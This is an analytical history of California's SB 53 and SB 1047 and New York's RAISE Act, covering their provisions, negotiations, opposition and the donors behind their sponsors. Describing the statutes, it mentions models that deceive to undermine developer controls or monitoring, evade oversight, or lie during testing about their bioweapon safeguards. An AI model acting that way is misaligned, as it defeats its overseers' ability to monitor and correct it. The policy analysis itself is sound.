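SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on *large frontier developers*, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights from theft and manages models that might evade oversight during internal use. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years.

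Everything turns on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
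- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

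- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this.

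Only the last kind can occur before any harm is done. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, gives the example of a developer that catches a model lying, during routine testing, about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work. The office called this rule the first of its kind in the world.

Whistleblower protection now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another department who finds the same evidence has only the older, general protections.

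Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of their safety policy. The committee's staff described a smaller duty, to report facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The fine they described applies only to large developers, so it is unclear what a smaller one would pay for failing to report an incident.

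Wiener also agreed with his interviewers that a company could comply by admitting it had no safety policy, and he expected embarrassment to prevent this. The staff describe a stricter rule for large developers, which must write a framework and follow it. But the state sets no minimum standard for a framework's contents, and a company can weaken its own if it publishes the new version with a justification.

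### How it compares with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | None; a large developer must follow its own published framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Yearly by outsiders, from 2026 | None; the framework must describe any use of outside evaluators |
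| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computation used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for hiding its precautions, misdescribing them or failing to carry them out, but not for choosing poor ones.

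SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. However, SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for cases of actual harm or imminent danger, while the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53 when a company has only failed to publish a document.

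In SB 53, the sponsors gave up the power to stop a dangerous release, which was central to SB 1047. They kept the written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute.

### Writing promises into law

The sponsors had already told legislators in 2024 that the large companies had promised to test their models. In 2025 they made those promises the basis of their case. Their July letter matched four parts of SB 53 to the working group's recommendations and described the new duties as minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. It mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction, and attributed the warnings to the developers and to Newsom's experts. In Encode AI's press release, Nathan Calvin said that Californians "do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety".

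In its letter to the committee, Anthropic made the best case for requiring by law what companies already do. It argued that companies with increasingly powerful models might face pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a common rule would remove that temptation. The law also turns a broken promise into a violation, but that matters only if someone can find out about it. The September text left this largely to the company's own reports and a small group of employees. The working group had recommended independent evaluation for this reason, so losing the audits weakened the "verify" half of its "trust but verify" formula.

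Anthropic announced its support on September 8, three days after the cuts, and KQED called it the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because "all these precise tests" would quickly become outdated. This overstated the bill's demands, since SB 1047 let developers choose their own tests. He also thought SB 53 could go further. The endorsement committed Anthropic to little that was new, because by its own account it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. It also stood to gain from a law that held its competitors to the same practice, though neither point makes its argument about competition wrong.

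### The opposition and the votes

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no letters opposing SB 53. Opponents appeared once the bill required companies to publish safety plans. By September, Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and a Los Angeles business federation opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association wanted further amendments.

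In its September letter, the coalition thanked Wiener for his changes but cited the working group's report against his bill. The report cautioned against deciding coverage by company size, because small developers can produce influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This was a good objection, and Newsom had made it when he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener's answer was a provision requiring the Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year from 2027. The coalition also wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified, more time to investigate incidents and 60 days to correct violations. It saw no need for whistleblower rules specific to one industry, but the existing laws it cited, such as the one on unsafe working conditions, would not obviously protect someone who reported a danger to the public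 that broke no rule.

In July, SB 53 passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12 to 0 and the privacy committee 10 to 0. These votes are better evidence of agreement than the earlier 37 to 0 vote in the Senate, because by July the bill contained the transparency duties. The Legislature gave final approval in September, in what Wiener's office called a bipartisan vote, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

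### Did the fringe charge return?

Chamber of Progress softened its criticism, dropping its earlier comparisons with Hollywood films. It still told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 made developers plan for misuse scenarios, many of them "speculative or unrealistic", and it called a model's escape from human control a highly abstract risk. In its letter, it also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the July 8 amendments had already replaced.

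The business coalition argued nearly the opposite. It complained that the bill ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", thereby accepting that models can be dangerous. No opponent called the sponsors doomers or mentioned effective altruism in the letters that the committee printed.

Legislators were uncertain about the danger. The committee's staff described mass harm by malicious users and loss of control over AI as "less-established risks" that scientists were still debating. They also told members that artificial general intelligence might not be far away, citing Sam Altman, Amodei and a scenario called *AI 2027*, along with an article by a sceptical journalist. The bill's proposed findings gave no date for any catastrophe, and its main duties would produce useful information even if dangerous models were decades away. A critic could nonetheless take the staff's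 comments as proof that short timelines had reached the Legislature's briefing papers.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an ally of the sponsors, was less cautious. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, he said that researchers and company leaders agreed that AI could cause catastrophes "in the near future", and complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

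The sponsors remained a target outside the Legislature, and OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Encode, that summer. After the signing, an interviewer described Wiener as part of the AI safety movement in a very broad sense, and Wiener neither accepted nor rejected the label. He said most people fell somewhere between effective altruists and accelerationists and wanted both innovation and protection for the public.

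## Who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and how much of it became law?

### Who drafted the bill

Wiener began with a short outline and recruited sponsors to help turn it into a bill, whereas Assemblymember Alex Bores says he wrote the first draft of New York's RAISE Act himself. In a late 2025 Tech Brew interview, *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, he dates that draft to August 2024, when SB 1047 was still before the California Legislature. He sent it to all the major AI developers, who returned it with marked changes. He wrote a second version in December and got another round of changes. He published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

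In *The RAISE Act*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores estimated that he had accepted about 90% of what the industry sent him. His estimate may be high, since he wanted the bill to look like a joint effort. Even if the true share was half that, the influence of the companies he meant to regulate on the text is better documented than that of any advocacy group.

Bores could plausibly have written the technical clauses without a sponsor's help. He has a master's degree in computer science focused on machine learning, and he worked in technology for nearly ten years, almost half of them at the data-analysis company Palantir. He did exchange ideas with others, and said that legislators pursuing frontier model bills in about six states shared a group text.

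Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the matching Senate bill three weeks after Bores introduced his, and twelve other senators had co-sponsored it by June. Gounardes steered it through the Senate, defended it in public, and later introduced the chapter amendment that replaced it. Bores's account of the drafting doesn't mention him, so his part in the original wording is unclear.

Advocacy groups publicly supported the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of the big technology companies, lists itself, Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters in a press release. Encode's vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, spoke for the bill when it passed, and Encode counts it among its "recent wins". Neither group claims in these statements to have drafted it. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, doesn't appear in Bores's account or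 on the list of supporters. Encode or the Secure AI Project may still have sent him language, and New York has no form that would have recorded it. The closest equivalent to California's list of sponsors and supporters is the memo of support, a letter that any organisation can write to legislators. Bores invited podcast listeners to send them, but a memo shows only that a group wanted the bill to pass.

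The charge that outsiders wrote a fear of catastrophe into law is therefore harder to make in New York, where Bores expressed that fear himself. *The RAISE Act* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, quotes him saying that the bill tries to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". Wiener said nothing so blunt about SB 1047. Bores also calls himself optimistic about AI in the short term and wary in the long term, and he admitted that his constituents probably wouldn't rank AI among their top concerns. The statute he wrote doesn't mention extinction. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

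### What Bores took from SB 1047

Bores studied the attacks on the California bill and thought that some were fair. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article about his unpublished draft, reports that he kept requirements for a developer to write a safety plan, have outsiders audit it, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The draft also used SB 1047's final size threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. "We're not talking about any model that exists right now," Bores said.

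His draft left out the parts of SB 1047 that had drawn opposition or would have cost money, including the Board of Frontier Models, the public computing cluster, and the requirement that companies be able to shut down a model completely. That requirement had alarmed open-source developers the most. The version he introduced in March also halved SB 1047's maximum fines, to 5% of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones.

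Bores's bill counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model too. *Knowledge distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, making it nearly as capable at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT. California's SB 1047 no longer covered such cheap copies after the 2024 amendments removed its clause on models of similar performance. The version of Bores's bill that passed set the minimum cost of a distilled copy at $5 million.

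The clause was narrower than it seems, because the bill's duties applied only to a *large developer*, one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled copy would not have qualified. The clause mainly covered the small, cheap versions that the biggest companies make of their own flagship models.

### The text of June 2025

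Bores summarized the March bill as requiring companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The version the Senate passed on June 12 included neither the outside review nor the whistleblower protection. Bores was still defending both on the podcast a month earlier. He admitted that the penalty for punishing a whistleblower, $10,000 for each employee, was "nothing compared to the resources here", and said he would like it to be much higher. The published accounts do not explain who wanted the two provisions removed.

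According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, a large developer had to do the following:

- write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, publish it with redactions, and show the state a nearly complete copy on request;
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years;
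- put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- review the protocol every year;
- report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours.

The bill also banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was SB 1047's central idea, which Wiener was leaving out of SB 53. The bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban covered more than public releases. Bores said on the podcast that more of the danger was now coming from internal use.

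Under the New York bill, critical harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human intervention. SB 1047 had a separate category for cyberattacks on infrastructure. The New York bill did not, so an attack on a power grid by a person using a model as a tool would probably not have counted, however much damage it caused.

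The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those sums equal the March percentages for a developer with $200 million in computing costs, so the change to fixed amounts lowered the maximum penalty for developers with higher costs and raised it for those with lower costs.

### Could developers foresee the harm?

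The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislative leaders that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. The group predicted that the bill would curb open-source development and that companies would withhold advanced models from New York, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The Alliance also objected that the safety protocol would create "layers of busy work" without clear standards for what was good enough.

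Billen replied for Encode that legislators had failed to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake by waiting until the harms of AI had arrived. That argument is about timing and doesn't address whether anyone can predict the harms. Gounardes (2025), *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, makes a comparison with letting a child ride in a car that has no seatbelt or airbags, but carmakers know roughly what happens in a crash.

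Bores told IAPP that the bill asked for less than the companies had promised the Biden administration, and that they had not acted as they promised. On a podcast, he compared the danger to tobacco companies denying that cigarettes caused cancer when they knew otherwise. He wanted to stop a company from releasing a model when its own tests had shown a massive risk, which the company could hardly call unforeseeable. But the bill's ban on releasing models was not limited to risks a company knew about.

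The bill's wording is a stronger rebuttal to the Alliance than its supporters' arguments. Harm done by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. A developer would therefore not have been responsible for an attack that nobody could have anticipated. The Alliance had a stronger case about standards, since the text did not define an unreasonable risk or specify a test for one.

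Open-source developers had particular reason to worry about this because they cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights. The bill treated open and closed models the same and required the protocol to cover whether others could modify the model in dangerous ways.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the New York bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions" a few months before the company endorsed SB 53. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes him to support its objection that the attorney general would decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. But the attorney general could only sue, and a judge would have decided. The foundation also described independent reviews that the final bill no longer contained, and gave the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people instead of 100.

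In August 2025, just after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI, the two legislators said this showed that the claim that compliance was impossible "was always a lie" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, 2025). The signatures do suggest that large companies can write safety plans to a government's specification. But they don't show that the companies could tell when a release would break New York's ban, which was the harder duty.

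Critics on the other side thought the bill aimed at the wrong harms. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, told MIT Technology Review that the bill focused on catastrophe and overlooked workplace surveillance, injuries caused by software that sets the pace of work, and the strain data centres put on power grids. Bores replied, much as Wiener had, that he had other bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and that fewer legislators were working on catastrophic risk.

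### Hochul's rewrite

Bores had said on the podcast that the June text need not be final, because New York governors can negotiate a chapter amendment before signing. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had changed about one in seven bills this way, a larger share than any of her predecessors. No law requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes after the governor signs, but no legislature has ever broken such a deal.

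The RAISE Act did not formally reach Hochul until December 9, six months after it passed. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, and the New York legislators used his signature to press for hers. Their statement that day, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), said that the RAISE Act, "like California's new law", ensured that developers had a plan for safety. It left out the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases, the largest difference between the two bills. If the bills did the same thing, Hochul had little reason to sign a text that differed from California's. Bores had also argued for uniform state rules, and had once copied a California law on employees' inventions exactly, so that companies would have one standard to follow.

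Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, the legislators refused it, and talks stalled until the two sides agreed to use California's law as the base and add to it. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and would have to report when they reasonably believed that one had happened. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a company handled risks, while California's law required a description of its approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the law.

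The legislators gave up the ban on dangerous releases. They also agreed to apply the main duties to companies based on their revenue, as California does, instead of their computing costs. Route Fifty noted that some AI companies spend billions of investors' dollars while earning very little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue. Both kinds of company could train a powerful model and escape the main duties.

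Hochul signed the June text on December 19, eight days after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity". Clark and the AI Alliance had made a similar complaint.

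Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment on January 8, 2026. It repealed the entire June article and replaced it with a new one. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28 and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Hochul signed it on March 27.

The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it as in force from March 19. New York therefore seems to have formally banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for eight days, which was hardly enough time to enforce the ban.

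| | Passed text, June 2025 | Agreement at signing, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models | Large developers, judged by revenue | Frontier developers with $500 million or more in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
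| Safety plan | Written and published, with reasonable protections | Written, published and followed, with measures described in detail | As agreed, with a yearly review |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Oversight | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers | The same office, with power to make rules; large developers file a disclosure statement |
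| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The 72-hour deadline is only a partial victory, because the final law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The June text required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Companies will have to report incidents to New York sooner than to California, but they will have to report fewer of them than the legislature intended in June.

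In other ways the final law is broader than the bill it replaced. It counts a risk to more than 50 people as catastrophic, while the June text required harm to at least 100. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, must provide incident reports and basic facts about each new model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

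New York's law goes furthest beyond California's in setting up a regulator. The Department of Financial Services can write rules for the whole act, while California's law gives its agency no such general power. Reason Foundation's complaint about officials setting the standards therefore fits the compromise much better than the bill it criticised. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The state can therefore object to a model over a missing filing, although it lost the power to object on the ground that the model is dangerous.

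### What the supporters said of the result

Hochul wrote that New York was "setting the national standard", although most of the act's wording came from California's law. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". His claim is defensible on deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and New York's act has no such clause. Bores made the more modest claim that the negotiators had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". This is fair, since opponents had hoped that no state would require more than California did.

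The Tech Oversight Project (2025) celebrated a victory over "Big Tech super PACs", one of which had already made Bores its first target. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was more reserved. In IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, he welcomed the New York and California laws as initial steps but said they should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Encode now lists the RAISE Act beside a later Illinois law, which it calls the nation's strongest. The Illinois law requires outside audits, a requirement that was removed from Bores's bill before it passed.

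## Whose money and interests were behind the sponsors and their opponents?

By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, each side was accusing the other of speaking for rich people with something to gain. Opponents pointed to a few donors who pay for much of the work on AI risk, and supporters pointed to investors with stakes in AI companies. Grant lists and tax returns support much of both accusations, but these records are incomplete because American law lets a 501(c)(4) group keep its donors' names off the public copy of its tax return.

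### Who paid the sponsors?

The two most important donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz gives through the foundation Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker associated with effective altruism. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects and assesses applications from groups concerned with "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". The table shows their general grants to the sponsors and to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister charity, by year of funding round.

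| Recipient | Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | $5,892,288 | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety | Jaan Tallinn | – | $931,000 | $2,446,000 | $289,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Jaan Tallinn | – | $420,000 | $2,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | Jaan Tallinn | – | – | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | Jaan Tallinn | – | – | – | $383,000 |

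Opponents of SB 1047 talked mostly about Open Philanthropy, and in July 2024 Pirate Wires put its grants to the Center at around $10 million, somewhat below the actual total. The first general grant was $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). The second, in April 2023, was $4,025,729, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023). A third, in October 2023, brought the total to about $11.1 million, and a separate grant for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes raised it to about $12.5 million.

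The critics said less about the third grant's purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes it as an "exit grant" to cover about one year of the Center's operations. Open Philanthropy had therefore decided to end its regular support four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, which makes it less likely that it was directing the campaign. But the money helped keep the Center running through most of 2024, and a general grant frees an organisation to spend its other income elsewhere. All of these grants went to the charity and none to the Action Fund, which sponsored the bill.

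The Center found other donors. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Revenue* (2026) puts the charity's 2024 income at $10.2 million, citing its tax filing. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of tax records, lists $333,333 in 2024 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 that summer.

Tallinn was much more important to the Action Fund itself. The fund received $3.53 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces. If Tallinn's two grants from that year's rounds both arrived within the year, they made up about three-quarters of that total. His 2023 grant would have made up a little over half of the $718,870 the fund raised in its first year. Donors' names are blacked out on the return, so the funder's own list is better evidence of these grants.

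The return also shows that the fund was small, with four employees in 2024 and spending of $2.39 million, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists and $476,914 on lawyers. Nathan Calvin earned $132,280 including benefits. Dan Hendrycks was its unpaid president, working about five hours a week, and its board had two voting members. The return lists sponsoring SB 1047 among the year's activities, but it does not divide the lobbying spending between Sacramento and Washington, where the fund had registered to lobby in September 2023.

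No similar figure exists for the opponents. California's lobbying reports show what a company paid its lobbyists in a quarter and which bills they worked on, but not how much it paid for work on each bill. The reports therefore don't show who spent more on SB 1047.

Encode's first grant from Tallinn was $50,000 in the 2024 round, paid through another charity. The 2025 grant was ten times larger and came when Encode had three full-time employees. Economic Security California Action does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2022 to 2026.

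### Why critics saw a network

Wiener's office and the Assembly's staff also drew on the work of groups that Tallinn funded but that did not sponsor the bills. The Alignment Research Center, the only organisation that Wiener's office named as a source of advice on his 2023 outline, received $3.2 million from Tallinn for its model-testing team in the first half of that year. AI Impacts, whose survey of researchers Wiener's office quoted after the veto, received $179,000 from him in the second half, when the survey took place. The Assembly's staff cited the scenario *AI 2027* in their analysis of SB 53, and Tallinn had given the group that wrote it, the AI Futures Project, $505,000 in the 2024 round and at least $1.5 million in the next.

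Ball and others had this in mind when they described AI safety as a small world that had got to lawmakers first, and the evidence supports them on the funding. A staff member who read a survey, a forecast, an expert's advice and a sponsor's letter could easily have taken them for four independent opinions. Different people wrote them, but the four groups behind them all depended partly on one man's judgement of what was worth funding.

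That does not mean Tallinn told any of them what to say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that changing groups of independent assessors recommend its grants and may go outside the donors' priorities. He also gave to groups that are not part of a doomsday movement, including Our World in Data, the Signal Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank that got $777,000 in the 2025 round. A donor who worries about AI will tend to fund people who already share the worry, so they would hold similar views even if the money changed nobody's mind. The money did let them work on the subject full time.

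Supporters were fairly relaxed about the charge. Scott Alexander joked on Astral Codex Ten that Economic Security California Action's parent network "isn't part of our conspiracy", calling it a generic progressive nonprofit. He thereby conceded that the other two sponsors of SB 1047 belonged to a recognisable circle that included him.

The sponsors also recruited allies outside effective altruism. Encode Justice signed up more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, to support SB 1047. Ball objected that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them dismissed it, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI. His objection weakens both the claim that only effective altruists supported the bill and the sponsors' claim that their wide coalition showed wide concern about catastrophe.

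### Gray Swan

In July 2024 Gray Swan, a company co-founded by Hendrycks, announced its public launch. It sold tools for testing AI models and making them safer. The Action Fund was then sponsoring a bill that would require developers to test their models and pay for outside audits.

Pirate Wires called this a potentially significant conflict of interest. It argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his own lobbying would create, and that Gray Swan's tools might become the accepted standard for judging whether a model was safe. Gray Swan had already won a British government contract worth about £129,000, which Pirate Wires thought could give the company a similar advantage in Britain. Pirate Wires first reported that the planned state agency would choose the auditors, but later withdrew that claim.

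Hendrycks replied on X that SB 1047's audits would be like an accounting firm's, checking whether a company had done what it said, not whether its tests were good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he took no part in any work of that sort. Pirate Wires answered that an accounting firm would still need data from testing tools like Gray Swan's product Shade, and that Hendrycks was more than an adviser because the company's website called him "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

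Pirate Wires had the stronger argument. Auditing differs from testing, but that does not help Hendrycks much, because a bill that makes companies test their models increases demand for testing tools whoever does the audit. He also testified for the bill in July, before Gray Swan launched, so legislators who heard him could not have learned of the company from its own publicity.

The Assembly privacy committee proposed making the audits compulsory. There is no sign that Hendrycks or the Action Fund asked for this, though they continued to support the bill after the requirement was added. Auditors would also have had few potential customers, since the bill covered only a handful of developers.

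Hendrycks later gave up his shares in Gray Swan. Alexander's account of the campaign, written after the veto, first said that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity. A footnote corrects this. The Gray Swan shares were worth far less, and Hendrycks says he separately turned down $20 million of equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

After that, the public record shows no way he stood to gain from Gray Swan's success, though his co-founders still did. But ownership is not the only possible source of bias, and Hendrycks remained a safety adviser to xAI. The bill would regulate xAI, which was the one large developer to back it without first asking for amendments. Alexander thought Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Hendrycks was therefore advising one AI company while running a group that lobbied for rules on all of them. Refusing the shares made this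 less troubling, but legislators were still entitled to know about it.

### Did the bills serve the big AI companies?

Opponents also argued that the bills were an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford lawyers, audits and safety staff, but a law that requires these of everyone may keep small competitors from getting started. The leading firms may therefore welcome such a law even though it costs them money. On this theory, the biggest developers should have supported the bills.

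| Bill | Large developers in favour | Large developers against, or seeking exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which asked for exemptions |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | None on the supporters' published list | Members of the AI Alliance, including IBM and Meta; Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised its definitions |

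Three of the biggest developers, Meta, OpenAI and Google, opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the charge that the bill was a plot by big companies. Alexander noticed that opponents who had made this charge did not withdraw it when those companies came out against the bill. Meta may have had a special reason to object, since it released its models openly and the rules were harder on open models. But OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed and would have gained from a burden on Meta, and they still opposed the bill.

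The cost and revenue thresholds in the California bills do not fit the theory either, because they kept the heaviest duties off startups, and a rule has to apply to newcomers to protect the leaders from them. Startups that build on openly released models could still be hurt if developers stopped releasing them, as the R Street letter had warned, but that would be a side effect and would hurt Meta as well.

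Alexander also looked at how share prices reacted to the veto. Just before it, prediction markets gave SB 1047 a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so the veto should have moved a company's share price by about a third of whatever the bill was worth to it. If the bill had been worth 6% of Alphabet's value, for instance, the veto should have cost Alphabet's shareholders about 2%. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the wider market. Alexander used this against opponents who had predicted a disaster for the industry, but it counts equally against the idea that the bill was a valuable gift to the leading companies. The test is crude, because share prices move by a per cent or two on an ordinary day, which would hide a small effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded.

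The charge is harder to dismiss when aimed at Anthropic alone, because SB 53 required the company's competitors to do what it already did. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part, so the two main donors to the groups behind these bills also had money in the company most willing to support the bills.

In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators. He also blamed it for the spread of state AI bills that he thought were damaging startups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a national standard, that startups were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies.

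Amodei was right about the exemption, and the order of events also counts against Sacks, since the campaign for SB 1047 was under way before Anthropic took a position on it. Anthropic later supported a law that suited it. That is an ordinary commercial interest, and it would exist whether or not the company was sincere about the danger. Its investors' gifts to advocacy groups are a separate reason for caution, although someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic might well both fund a laboratory that promised to be careful and campaign for rules for other laboratories.

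### The investors who opposed the bills

Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, invests in AI companies, as do many of the founders and investors who signed letters against the bill. Alexander names Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as its other influential opponents in Silicon Valley. Conway, a close ally of Newsom, had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall vote in 2021. Alexander says that Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, but that he doesn't fully understand why, since Conway had no more invested in AI than many others did. This account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill and does not show that Conway's view decided the veto.

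Fei-Fei Li's AI startup is a clearer example of an interest the public might have wanted to know about. Li had founded the company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and it was worth more than a billion dollars. Members of Congress cited her Fortune article against SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, described her as California's top AI academic. According to a passage Alexander quotes, neither the article nor the politicians' statements mentioned the startup.

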